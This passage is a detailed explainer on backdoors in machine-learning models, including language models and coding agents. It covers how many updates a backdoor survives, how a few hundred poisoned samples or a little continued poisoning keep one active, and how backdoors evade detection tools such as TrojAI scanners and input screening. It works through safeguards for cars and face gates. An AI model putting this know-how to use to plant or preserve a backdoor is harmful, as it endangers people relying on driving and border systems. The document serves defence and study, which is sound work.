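Retraining a model on clean data usually weakens a backdoor, even if the owner doesn't know the backdoor is there. In some experiments one update removed it, while in others it worked almost as well as before, even after retraining on thousands of clean examples. The tests with cones, umbrellas and sunglasses mostly used freshly trained models, so their success rates may not hold for a car or gate whose model has been updated several times.

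### How many updates a backdoor survives

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied how long a backdoor lasts in a model that its owner keeps updating, in *Can Backdoor Attacks Survive Time-Varying Models?* They define survivability as the number of later updates through which the attack success rate stays above a set level. If the rate is 90% after the first update and 70%, 55% and 40% after the next three, the backdoor's survivability is three at the 50% level and one at the 75% level.

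Researchers trained small image classifiers on two public collections, CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They simulated data drift, a gradual change in the input data, by rotating the images another 2° before each update, as if a camera were slowly tilting. Without updates, a CIFAR10 model's accuracy fell from 92% to 47%, while fine-tuning on the rotated images kept it at 83% or above.

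The simulated attacker poisoned the data once, either for the initial training or for the first update, with a small yellow square as the trigger. Fourteen clean updates followed. The table gives the average number of updates the backdoor survived on CIFAR10, over five models. These figures are from the 2022 version; the 2023 revision, *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, poisons 10% of the data by default and runs 15 updates.

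| Poisoned share | Planted in initial training, 25% level | Planted in initial training, 50% level | Planted in first update, 25% level | Planted in first update, 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.2 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 9.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 3.4 |

At the 75% level, most of these backdoors lasted less than one update. Backdoors planted during initial training generally lasted longer, probably because full training spreads them more widely through the network. More poisoned data made backdoors planted in an update last longer but had the opposite effect on those planted during initial training. Li and colleagues did not explain this difference.

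The researchers conclude that a backdoor from a single round of poisoning does not survive more than a few updates, but their tables contain exceptions. When the trigger covered a quarter of the image, the success rate stayed above 25% for nearly all 14 updates. On the handwritten digits, even the small trigger's success rate stayed above 75% for an average of 13.4 updates if the attacker had poisoned 10% of the initial training data. Rotation mattered less for the digits. A model without updates still scored 91%, so fine-tuning may have had less to change.

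Backdoors disappeared sooner when the data drifted faster. With 5% poison in the first update, a backdoor survived 9.4 updates at the 25% level with no image rotation, 5.4 with 2° of rotation per update and 3.4 with 6°. Gradual changes in hue had a larger effect, cutting survivability from 9.6 updates to 1.4.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered even more. When it was raised from 0.005 to 0.01, the backdoor survived 5.4 updates instead of 7.2, and at 0.1 it survived only one. Raising the rate and then lowering it during training usually removed small-trigger backdoors in a single update, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A maker whose cameras and surroundings barely change has little reason to retrain at such high rates, so a backdoor would last longer in its models.

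### A theorem for simpler models

The 2023 revision also contains a theorem about how quickly fine-tuning on clean data undoes poisoning. It says that the poisoned model comes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean model, the one that clean data alone would have produced, in

$$N = \frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\varepsilon\,\bigl(\alpha\,\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_b\bigr)}$$

iterations. An iteration is one adjustment of the weights, so a single model update contains many of them. The other symbols are:

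- $\alpha$, the share of the original training data that the attacker poisoned
- $\gamma_p$, the steepest slope that the loss on poisoned data can have
- $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$, the least curvature of the loss on poisoned data and on benign (clean) data

The theorem assumes that both losses are strongly convex. A strongly convex loss, plotted against the weights, is shaped like a bowl that curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point.

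Training on a mix of clean and poisoned data minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. At the clean model's weights, the clean loss has zero gradient, so the gradient of the sum comes only from the poisoned data and has size at most $\alpha\gamma_p$. The curvature of the sum is at least $\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b$. Dividing the gradient bound by the curvature bound gives the greatest possible distance between the poisoned and clean models, and dividing that distance by $\varepsilon$ gives the formula for $N$.

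If $\gamma_p$, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ all equal 1, the bracketed term also equals 1 and the formula reduces to $\alpha/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a model with 10% poisoned data needs $0.10/0.01 = 10$ iterations, while one with 1% needs $0.01/0.01 = 1$.

These constants are arbitrary, so the counts do not predict what happens in a real network. One update in the CIFAR10 experiments probably took more than 200 iterations, and many backdoors survived several updates. The theorem also implies that more poison always takes longer to undo. This was true of backdoors planted in the first update but not of those planted in the initial training.

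The convexity assumption doesn't hold for deep networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the network's behaviour, so the loss has many equally low points instead of the single one in a bowl-shaped loss. Fine-tuning can settle into a low point near the poisoned starting weights, where the model handles clean images well but still contains the backdoor.

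The loss can also be flat in some directions. If a weight matters only when the trigger appears, changing it does not affect the loss on clean images. The curvature $\sigma_b$ is then zero in that direction, and clean training produces no gradient to move the weight. The theorem therefore makes forgetting plausible, but the owner of a driving model cannot use it to confirm that the model has forgotten the backdoor.

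### Why fine-tuning is an unreliable cure

Earlier work on fixed models had found that a round of fine-tuning on clean data might not help. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) fine-tuned three backdoored networks and measured the attack success rate before and after.

| Network | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 43.5% |
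| Traffic-sign detection | 99.1% | 92.1% |

Liu and colleagues trace the failures to neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Training adjusts a neuron's weights only if at least one example activates it, so training on clean examples doesn't change a neuron that responds only to the trigger. Deleting the least active neurons before fine-tuning lowered the traffic-sign attack's success rate to 28.8%. That attack was harder to defeat because any wrong answer counted as a success.

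The silent neurons are probably only part of the explanation. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of ways to remove backdoors, cites measurements in which most of a network's filters responded to the trigger to some degree, with no clear boundary between clean and backdoored filters. It also found plain fine-tuning largely ineffective, perhaps because the weights stayed in a nearby local minimum of the loss.

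Other results differ on whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, or a stronger version of it, easily removed backdoors from image classifiers. But *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) found that an object detector still had an average precision below 15% on triggered images after fine-tuning on clean ones.

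Differences in learning rate, data and type of model could explain much of this disagreement. The permanence study and the 2018 results also conflict less than they seem to. With 5% poison in the first update, the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR10 stayed above 50% for an average of 2.4 further updates, so an owner who fine-tuned once and stopped could easily still have a working backdoor. Forgetting the backdoor took repeated updates or large changes to the weights.

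Removing the backdoor also required clean data. When Li and colleagues let the attacker keep poisoning, corrupting 0.05% of the data in each later update kept the attack's success rate above 75% for 12 of the 14 updates. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the data to plant the backdoor, and without further poisoning the success rate stayed above 75% for only 0.2 updates. The learning-rate schedule that had removed one-time backdoors only reduced the 12 updates to 10.8. A dishonest contractor who supplies photographs for every release of a pedestrian detector could therefore maintain a backdoor by poisoning very few of them.

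A low attack success rate after cleaning also may not mean the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that traces can remain in a model that no longer responds to the trigger, and that an attacker may be able to revive the backdoor.

### Backdoors designed to outlast updates

Continual learning means training one model on a series of tasks while trying to stop it from forgetting the earlier ones. Some methods replay old examples alongside new ones, and others penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) points out that the same techniques might preserve a backdoor.

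*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) found that continual-learning methods did not preserve ordinary backdoors. Three well-known attacks on an image classifier failed after it learned two or three new tasks. The paper's own backdoors, which were designed to persist, had average success rates of around 90% under both kinds of continual-learning method tested.

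Research on other models finds the same difference. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), users fine-tuned robot-control models on clean demonstrations. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that write and run code. The table gives attack success rates after clean training.

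| Models | Ordinary backdoors | Backdoors designed to last |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifiers | Failed after two or three tasks | 82% to 95% |
| Robot controllers, in simulation | 8% to 32% | 95% |
| Coding agents | 7% to 20% | 21% to 74% |

On a real robot arm, Zhou and colleagues found that the trigger stopped the robot from completing its task 80% of the time with the lasting backdoor and 37% of the time with an earlier one. Stopping a task is easier than causing a particular harmful movement. Without the trigger, the backdoored robot controllers completed 95.0% of simulated tasks, compared with 96.4% for clean ones.

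The coding agents then went through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, which changed the attack success rate by at most two percentage points in the main test. Zhan and colleagues used only 100 triggered inputs per model, so changes that small could be chance, but the second stage clearly did not remove what remained of the backdoors after the first. Extra fine-tuning on the same clean data also failed to eliminate the ordinary backdoor in the one model where they tried it.

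*BadGCL* (2026) reports a similar gap for graph models, which learn from networks of linked items. Attacks designed for fixed models mostly faded as the model learned new tasks, but the attack designed for models that keep learning still had a success rate close to 100% in its best cases.

However, ordinary backdoors do not always fade. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that backdoors in software agents still had success rates above 90% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean samples. Those backdoors were planted by poisoning a quarter or half of the training data, which may partly explain the difference from the coding agents.

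A high initial success rate doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted several backdoors in a language model, all of which worked almost every time. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rates fell slowly, some faster than others, and the researchers could not say why some backdoors lasted better.

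In the robot and coding-agent studies, the attacker controlled the whole model before the user received it. A contractor who can only add photographs has much less influence over where in the network a backdoor ends up. The most durable backdoors are therefore mainly a risk from bought or downloaded models, one of the three points of entry. The studies covered here tested small classifiers, simulated robots and coding agents rather than driving systems, and none followed a backdoor through the updates of a real car or border gate.

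An update can also make matters worse. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) showed that a model can pass inspection and acquire the harmful behaviour only after a benign update. An inspection of the weights a supplier delivered therefore does not cover the model once the buyer has fine-tuned it.

### Four ways to update a model

A maker that wants to remove a possible backdoor must consider both the old weights and the training data. Light fine-tuning makes a few small adjustments, sometimes only to the last layers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer, for longer or at a higher learning rate. Retraining from scratch discards the old weights and starts from random ones, using either the existing data or data the maker has audited for poison.

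| Update practice | Effect on an existing backdoor | How the backdoor can remain or return |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | Weakens it, sometimes only slightly | The weights that respond to the trigger barely change; the update can also activate dormant behaviour |
| Full fine-tuning | Removes many ordinary backdoors | Backdoors designed to last can survive or reappear; new poison reinforces them |
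| From scratch, same data pool | Removes anything stored only in the old weights | Poisoned examples in the pool plant it again |
| From scratch, audited data | Removes it if the audit found all the harmful examples | The audit missed some, or the maker reused a compromised component |

Retraining from scratch on the same pool is the wrong remedy for poisoned data, because the poisoned examples are still in the pool. When Li and colleagues retrained on all the old and new images at each update, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. A new pedestrian detector trained on the contractor's poisoned photographs would likewise learn to miss people wearing the printed pattern, just as the old one did. Lightly fine-tuning the old detector on clean photographs might be safer than retraining it from scratch.

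The same practice works well against a backdoor that came with a bought model, provided the maker starts from random weights. Many teams use "retraining" to mean fine-tuning the same downloaded network again, which would restore the backdoor at full strength.

Distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an old one's answers, can remove some backdoors and pass on others. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), conventional backdoors worked almost perfectly in the old image classifier but almost never in the new one. The clean training images did not contain the trigger, so the new model had no examples of the old one's response to it. A different kind of backdoor did carry over. Waymo distills its in-car models from larger teacher models, and these results suggest that doing so could block some, but not all, of the teachers' backdoors.

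Makers often prefer fine-tuning because it is faster. In the 2018 experiments, fine-tuning one network took less than an hour, while training it from scratch could take more than six days. A maker can also retrain from scratch on new data alone, which excludes old poisoned data without an audit. However, this requires a large and varied new dataset, and a driving model trained only on this year's road data might not learn to handle rare situations recorded in earlier years.

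Auditing is difficult because a small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained language models of four sizes and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in all of them, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, so a maker can't rely on adding clean data to dilute them. The study covered only text, and the numbers for images could differ.

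Spot checks would often miss so few examples. If 250 photographs in a pool of one million are poisoned, an auditor who examines 1,000 at random has a 22% chance of seeing at least one. Examining 10,000 raises the chance to 92%, but the auditor still has to recognise that something is wrong with the photograph. Records of who supplied each batch are more useful, because a maker that distrusts one contractor can remove everything that contractor sent.

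Removing the contractor's photographs from the data pool doesn't change the model in service. It keeps what it learned from them until the maker replaces its weights, preferably with those of a network trained from scratch on the remaining data. Restoring an earlier version is quicker, but it helps only if that version was never trained on the photographs.

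## Testing and inspecting an updated model

Retraining a model doesn't necessarily remove an old backdoor, and the new data may add one. Testing the new version can miss a silent backdoor, because such a backdoor has no effect on the ordinary inputs that tests mostly use.

### What a test without the trigger measures

Let $p_0$ be the rate at which a model fails on ordinary inputs, $s$ the attack success rate, and $q$ the share of inputs that carry the trigger. The overall failure rate is

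$$p = (1-q)\,p_0 + q\,s.$$

A test set with no triggered inputs has $q = 0$, so the test returns $p_0$ whatever the backdoor's success rate $s$ is, even if the backdoor works every time.

Take a detector that misses one ordinary stop sign in a million, so $p_0 = 10^{-6}$. One sign in 100,000 carries a sticker that acts as the trigger ($q = 10^{-5}$), and the backdoor works on 90% of those signs ($s = 0.9$). Then

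$$p = 0.99999 \times 10^{-6} + 10^{-5} \times 0.9 \approx 10^{-5}.$$

The detector fails ten times as often on the road as it did in the test. If an authority had certified it at one failure in a million, the actual rate would be one in 100,000, even though every measurement behind the certificate was accurate.

A bigger test set helps only if it comes from the same roads. A random sample of 10,000 signs has about a 10% chance of including a stickered one, and a sample of about 300,000 raises that chance to 95%. Even then, the engineers might see one missed sign with a sticker on it and conclude that the sticker had covered too much of the lettering.

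The attacker also has some control over $q$. It may average one sign in 100,000 over a quiet year, but an attacker can put the sticker on every stop sign along one street, which brings $q$ close to 1 for cars there. A failure rate averaged over past driving therefore doesn't limit the failure rate during an attack.

### Miles without a failure

Driverless-car companies also point to miles driven without a particular kind of accident. If a failure has probability $p$ in each mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

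$$p = \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. If a kind of failure had never occurred in Waymo's 270 million driverless miles, its rate would be below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. That is roughly the rate at which people die on American roads, so even this much driving can't show that a fatal fault is much rarer than that.

The bound also applies only to the conditions the cars drove in and the software they ran. Waymo's cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 550,000 a day. A week after an update had reached every car, the fleet would have driven about 3.9 million miles with the new weights, and the bound on the rate of a failure not yet seen would be about 78 per 100 million miles. At the same pace, it would take 16 months to bring the bound back down to 1.1, and Waymo would probably have updated the model again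 by then.

Engineers can reasonably reuse some evidence from the old version, because most of the car's behaviour will not have changed. This works better for ordinary faults than for backdoors, because a new version can drive just like the old one for millions of miles and still behave differently when the backdoor's trigger appears.

### Hidden conditions in certified vehicles

Vehicle software has contained hidden conditional behaviour before, in ordinary code. Volkswagen began selling diesel cars with a "defeat device" in the United States in the 2009 model year. The engine software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and the time since the engine had started to detect a laboratory emissions test. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides,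 according to a September 2015 notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Official tests had by then failed to detect the device for about six years, and Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

The discovery came from road tests rather than from reading code. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. After California's regulator questioned Volkswagen, the company recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. The regulator tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much.

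In its 2017 plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted that the update was partly meant to switch off the emission controls more quickly outside tests. The company had told regulators that its purpose was to improve durability and emissions. Anyone who checked only that the update came from Volkswagen would have approved it.

Once people knew what to look for, they could search the code. Contag and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), automatically scanned about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible defeat device in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years.

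The other precedent, involving Polish trains, is still in dispute. The regional operator Lower Silesian Railways has eleven Impuls trains, made by the Polish company Newag, that need an overhaul after a million kilometres. An independent repair firm, SPS, won the contract. According to RAILTARGET, a railway news site, the trains would not run after the overhaul, and Newag refused to help. The fault was attributed to a "safety system" that did not appear in 20,000 pages of documentation.

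SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who got the trains running after two months of analysing the software, according to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*. They had found the coordinates of repair workshops in the code. 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* reports that a train locked itself if its GPS tracker showed it had spent a certain number of days at an independent workshop. The researchers examined 29 trains from several operators and found locks in 24. They also found a sequence of buttons in the cab that released the lock, but a later software update removed that option.

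Newag denies putting locks in the software. Newag (2025) writes that it can't take responsibility for anomalies caused by unauthorised interference with the control systems, and that such interference endangers passengers. It also demanded that operators withdraw the repaired trains, on safety grounds that 404 Media considered unsubstantiated.

In July 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that Newag had sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. SPS was planning a counterclaim, and Polish competition officials and prosecutors had opened their own cases. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* puts Newag's claims at $1.7 million in one court and $1.36 million in another. No published ruling appears to have settled who wrote the locks.

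The failure-rate formula helps explain how each case came to light. Volkswagen's hidden condition was absent in the laboratory but present in nearly all normal driving, so $q$ went from 0 to almost 1 as soon as somebody measured a car on the road. The condition in the Newag trains was absent from everyday service and appeared only when the trains went to an outside workshop, but the researchers could then examine readable instructions that contained map coordinates. A backdoor in a deep network can be as rare in service as the Newag lock, and the network's weights file contains no such readable instructions.

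### TrojAI and the search for backdoors in finished models

The largest effort to find backdoors in finished networks was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It started in 2020 and expanded in 2022 to include removing backdoors, which it calls trojans. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see the training data.

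Research teams submitted detectors that estimate whether a model contains a backdoor, and NIST ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The first round, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds added object detectors, agents trained by trial and error, models that detect malicious PDF files or network traffic, and large language models.

Methods for inspecting models look for different signs of a backdoor.

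| Method | What it looks for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | A small change that pushes many different inputs to the same answer | Slow, and the trigger may not be a fixed pattern |
| Weight analysis | Weights that differ statistically from those of clean models | Needs comparable models; the signs fade in large ones |
| Activation analysis | Neurons or groups of examples that behave unusually | Often needs the poisoned examples |
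| Input screening | An input whose answer is suspiciously stable or unstable when altered | False alarms and delay in service |

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from a model's possible outputs to find a backdoor's trigger. For a road-sign classifier, the inspector's software searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign a given label to almost any sign, and repeats this for every label. If a tiny patch is enough for "speed limit" but every other label needs a large one, "speed limit" is a suspected backdoor target. Reese and colleagues judge this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, but it requires a lot of computation.

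The search needs a list of possible answers. A classifier that recognises 50 kinds of sign has such a list, but a network that computes face templates can place a face anywhere in a 128-dimensional space. Raj and colleagues had some success with face recognition models that they knew contained a backdoor. The task is harder for an inspector who doesn't know whether a model contains one.

Weight analysis compares a model's weights with those of other models, some of them known to be clean, and looks for statistical differences without running the model. It is fast, and in TrojAI it worked best on small models with a good set of models for comparison. In large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor became too faint for it to detect. A robotaxi company may also have only a few dozen earlier versions of its driving model to compare, and they may all descend from the same possibly compromised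 ancestor.

Activation analysis examines how a model's neurons respond to examples. If a contractor has relabelled stickered stop signs as speed limits, the activations for those photographs may form a separate group from those for real speed-limit signs, even though both have the same label. Abbasi and colleagues find filters based on this analysis effective against many attacks that use patches and false labels. But an inspector who doesn't have the stickered photographs can't find the group.

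Input screening runs while the model is in service, so it can examine a real trigger when one arrives. In 2019 tests, STRIP, the check mentioned in EASA's guidance, wrongly passed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs when set to reject 1% of clean ones. On two datasets, one of them German road signs, it made no errors of either kind. The tests used small images and fixed triggers, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that triggers tailored to each input can get round checks of this sort.

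Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be hard to tolerate. A car that screened ten camera frames a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. An airport that screened 100,000 honest travellers a day would stop 1,000 of them, more than twice as many as the face matcher itself rejected at the middle threshold in the earlier example.

False alarms also limit what a scan of finished models can establish. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 models will flag nine of the ten backdoored ones and about 500 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged models contain a backdoor, so someone has to investigate each one by other means. The detector would be far more useful on a model from a supplier already under suspicion, because a backdoor is more likely there.

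A detector's performance on one type of model is a poor guide to its performance on another. TrojAI's teams had to do significant work to adapt their detectors from one domain to the next, and a technique that worked on images often failed on language. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a scanner that did well on image classifiers will be reliable on an end-to-end driving model. Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. This matters for driving too, since Waymo trained one of its networks with Google's general-purpose Gemini model.

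After four years of competitions, TrojAI had not produced a reliable way to remove a backdoor. The teams could weaken a backdoor but could not be certain that the model was clean afterwards.

### Inspecting the structure

Hidden branches, the backdoors built into a network's architecture, should be easier to find than backdoors in the weights, because an inspector can draw the network as a diagram of operations and look for a path that doesn't belong. In practice, people miss them. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a branch the researchers had inserted.

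Software can compare the model's computation graph before and after each conversion step, which would reveal a simple branch added by a compromised export tool. But an attacker can spread the branch over many layers so that no single part looks wrong. In one design, the compiler inserts the branch so late that only someone who disassembles the finished machine code can find the trigger.

Structural checks are worthwhile because even retraining from scratch may not disable a hidden branch in the network. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean images. The hidden branch still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

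### Triggers that nobody planted

Another problem for inspectors is that models can contain triggers that nobody planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 models with no known tampering and searched them for the kinds of trigger that attackers plant, from patches to colour filters. They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model.

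One square patch, about 22 pixels wide, covered 0.9% of the picture. It made an image classifier give one particular wrong answer 93.82% of the time when added to the 50,000 images in a standard validation set. A patch that attackers had planted in a comparable model covered 4.6% of the picture. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, the single word "tomatoes" flipped the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

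These natural triggers come mainly from the composition of the training data. Reese and colleagues, who also found natural triggers in TrojAI, give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for such a shortcut and use it without tampering with the training. This is similar to an adversarial example, except that one fixed pattern works on nearly every input.

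An inspector who finds a trigger in a model can't conclude that somebody planted it. Trigger reconstruction may find a natural trigger, a small patch that controls a model nobody has tampered with. The patch's size doesn't show whether it was planted, since natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones. A maker that wants a safe car should repair the weakness either way, but an investigator who wants to hold a supplier responsible needs other evidence, such as training records.

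Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the natural triggers, about a fifth of the total. Tao and colleagues could remove the kinds they studied by retraining models with the triggers they had found, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Running that search on every update would be useful to a maker even if no attacker exists.

### A proof that inspection can fail

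Better scanners will help, but there is a mathematical limit to what any scanner can guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two main results about a dishonest supplier who trains a model for a customer. In both results, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no inspector could find it in a feasible amount of computing time.

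Some customers can only feed inputs to a model and read its answers. One result shows that a supplier can add a backdoor to any model so that such a customer can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor, however many ordinary tests they run. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of the internet's security already does.

The other result covers a customer who also has all the weights and the training data. It relies on a stronger assumption, that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve. It applies to particular learning methods that use random features. The supplier trains on the correct data with the correct method and tampers only with the random numbers. The customer can't feasibly distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

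Nobody has proved the stronger result for the large, conventionally trained networks that drive cars, so a scanner could still find every backdoor that real attackers plant. Kaneko also showed that an attacker who can only poison labels doesn't get this kind of protection. But the theorem does imply that no practical inspection can certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors.

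Abbasi and colleagues mention a narrower guarantee, a proof that covers only a restricted family of triggers, such as patches up to a certain size. Such a proof could be valuable against stickers on road signs, but it would not cover the delivery rider or an umbrella held overhead.

### Provenance and signatures

If inspectors can't rely on finding a backdoor in the weights, the model's history becomes more important. Provenance is a record of where the data and components came from, who changed them and what software processed them. A maker with this record can refuse components of unknown origin and, if a contractor later turns out to be dishonest, identify every model trained on that contractor's photographs.

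Attacks on the software around AI models show that this risk is practical. In December 2022, attackers hijacked a component that developers downloaded with test versions of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training networks. In February 2024, models containing malicious code turned up on Hugging Face. Childress and colleagues list both incidents among recent breaches. Both involved conventional malware rather than backdoors in weights, but a poisoned model could arrive by the same route.

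A provenance record can correctly list the contractor's name, the date and the number of photographs even if the photographs are poisoned. Reese and colleagues add that no single organisation can practically vet all the public data and third-party models it uses. The record narrows the search after something has gone wrong and may deter a supplier who expects to be traced, but the photographs still need to be checked.

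A digital signature on the model strongly protects one part of this chain, the update channel, against tampering. The UN rules on update integrity already push manufacturers towards signing their models.

But a signature doesn't prove that the file was harmless when the maker signed it. Volkswagen's 2014 update and the poisoned pedestrian detector would both have passed a signature check.

A signature check at installation can also miss later changes. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that flip a single bit in a device's memory while the model is running, after any check of the stored file. Protecting against this requires safeguards in the hardware. Signing only the final file also leaves the export tools unprotected. Signing the training data list, the trained weights and the converted file separately would let an investigator find the step that introduced an unexpected change.

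### Comparing the old version with the new

A maker that has both versions of a model can run them on the same recordings and study every case where their outputs differ. The recordings don't need labels, so the comparison can cover far more driving than an ordinary accuracy test. It could have exposed the change behind Waymo's school-bus fault, since the August release altered the forecasts for cars waiting behind a bus. Engineers would still have had to trace how that change affected the planner.

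The comparison can reveal a backdoor that entered with the latest update if the trigger appears in the recordings, but the relevant cases may be hard to find. If ten of a million recorded pedestrians wear the printed pattern that makes the new detector fail, it might miss nine of them. If the two versions differ on 0.5% of pedestrians, those nine cases are mixed in with about 5,000 disagreements. An engineer who randomly samples 100 disagreements has only about a 17% chance of seeing any of the nine.

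Software that groups similar disagreements would improve the odds of noticing the nine people, because they all wear the same unusual kind of coat. Reviewing the most severe changes first would also help. A pedestrian whom the old detector clearly detected at ten metres and the new one misses should be reviewed before a hundred cases in which a box moved by a few pixels.

Comparing the old and new versions cannot reveal a backdoor that both share. If the backdoor came with the downloaded network that the maker has been fine-tuning for years, both versions will agree on the triggered inputs, and the update will appear to pass. Comparing the new version with an unrelated model, trained by other people on other data, avoids this problem, although the two will disagree on ordinary inputs much more often.

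### Checks that do not depend on the model

Some safeguards try to prevent harm from a model's mistakes whatever their cause, including a backdoor. A separate program can compare a car's proposed path with the map, the traffic laws and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and reject it if it is dangerous. In the tests of complete face recognition systems, the liveness check stopped about 80% of the faces with a patch that triggered the template network's backdoor, although its designers had built it to detect printed photographs and masks.

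A checker is less useful if it fails on the same inputs as the model it checks. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave programmers at two universities the same specification and ran the resulting 27 programs on a million tests. The programmers had worked separately, but their programs failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

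Learned checkers are likely to share even more. Two networks trained on the same contractor's photographs can learn the same backdoor, and two networks fine-tuned from the same downloaded model can inherit it. To be usefully independent, a checker needs different data, a different supplier and, where possible, a different operating principle. A short piece of ordinary code that brakes when lidar measures a solid object ten metres ahead can't learn a trigger from poisoned images. But it will sometimes brake for a drifting plastic bag, so the maker has to accept some unnecessary stops or set it to brake only late.

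Using different sensors helps for similar reasons. A printed pattern that fools a camera network doesn't change the distance that radar or lidar measures. But this advantage can disappear when one network merges the measurements, as when the rear-window panel fooled a combined lidar and camera detector. A maker that wants protection from backdoors should keep at least one path from a sensor to the brakes outside the merged network. That path is somewhat less accurate in ordinary driving because it lacks the benefit of merged sensors.

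The equivalent for face verification is a second authentication factor. NIST's guidelines allow a biometric for login only together with a physical device that the person holds. An attacker whose sunglasses trigger the backdoor then still needs the victim's phone or security key. The same requirement protects against false matches caused by a mask or a chance resemblance.

A second factor is weaker when the attacker already has it. A phone thief has the device, so the face check may be the only remaining barrier until the phone asks for its passcode. At a border gate, an accomplice can lend the attacker a passport. A second factor also doesn't protect against a trigger that prevents a match, such as one that hides a wanted person from watchlist cameras. Nor can a driverless car use a passcode to confirm that the road is clear.

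### Staged release and rollback

A maker can also release a new model to a few cars or gates first. If the model fails in an obvious way, the failure affects only those few while the rest keep the old version. Waymo releases software this way, but monitoring revealed the school-bus fault only after the faulty version had gone to the whole fleet.

Whether a small first stage encounters a trigger depends largely on chance. If each car would encounter the trigger by chance once a year, a one-week trial in 1% of Waymo's fleet, or 45 cars, has a 58% chance of including at least one encounter. For a trigger that each car would encounter once in ten years, the chance is 8%, yet the full fleet would encounter it more than once a day. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait until every car has the update before using it.

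Whoever runs the trial also needs a way to notice the failure. A car that brakes hard for no reason leaves a record, but a face gate that accepts the wrong person logs a normal match. Extending the trial from a week to a month would only produce more logs that look normal. Checking a random sample of accepted travellers by hand during the trial would take staff time, but it would give the operator some chance of catching a false match.

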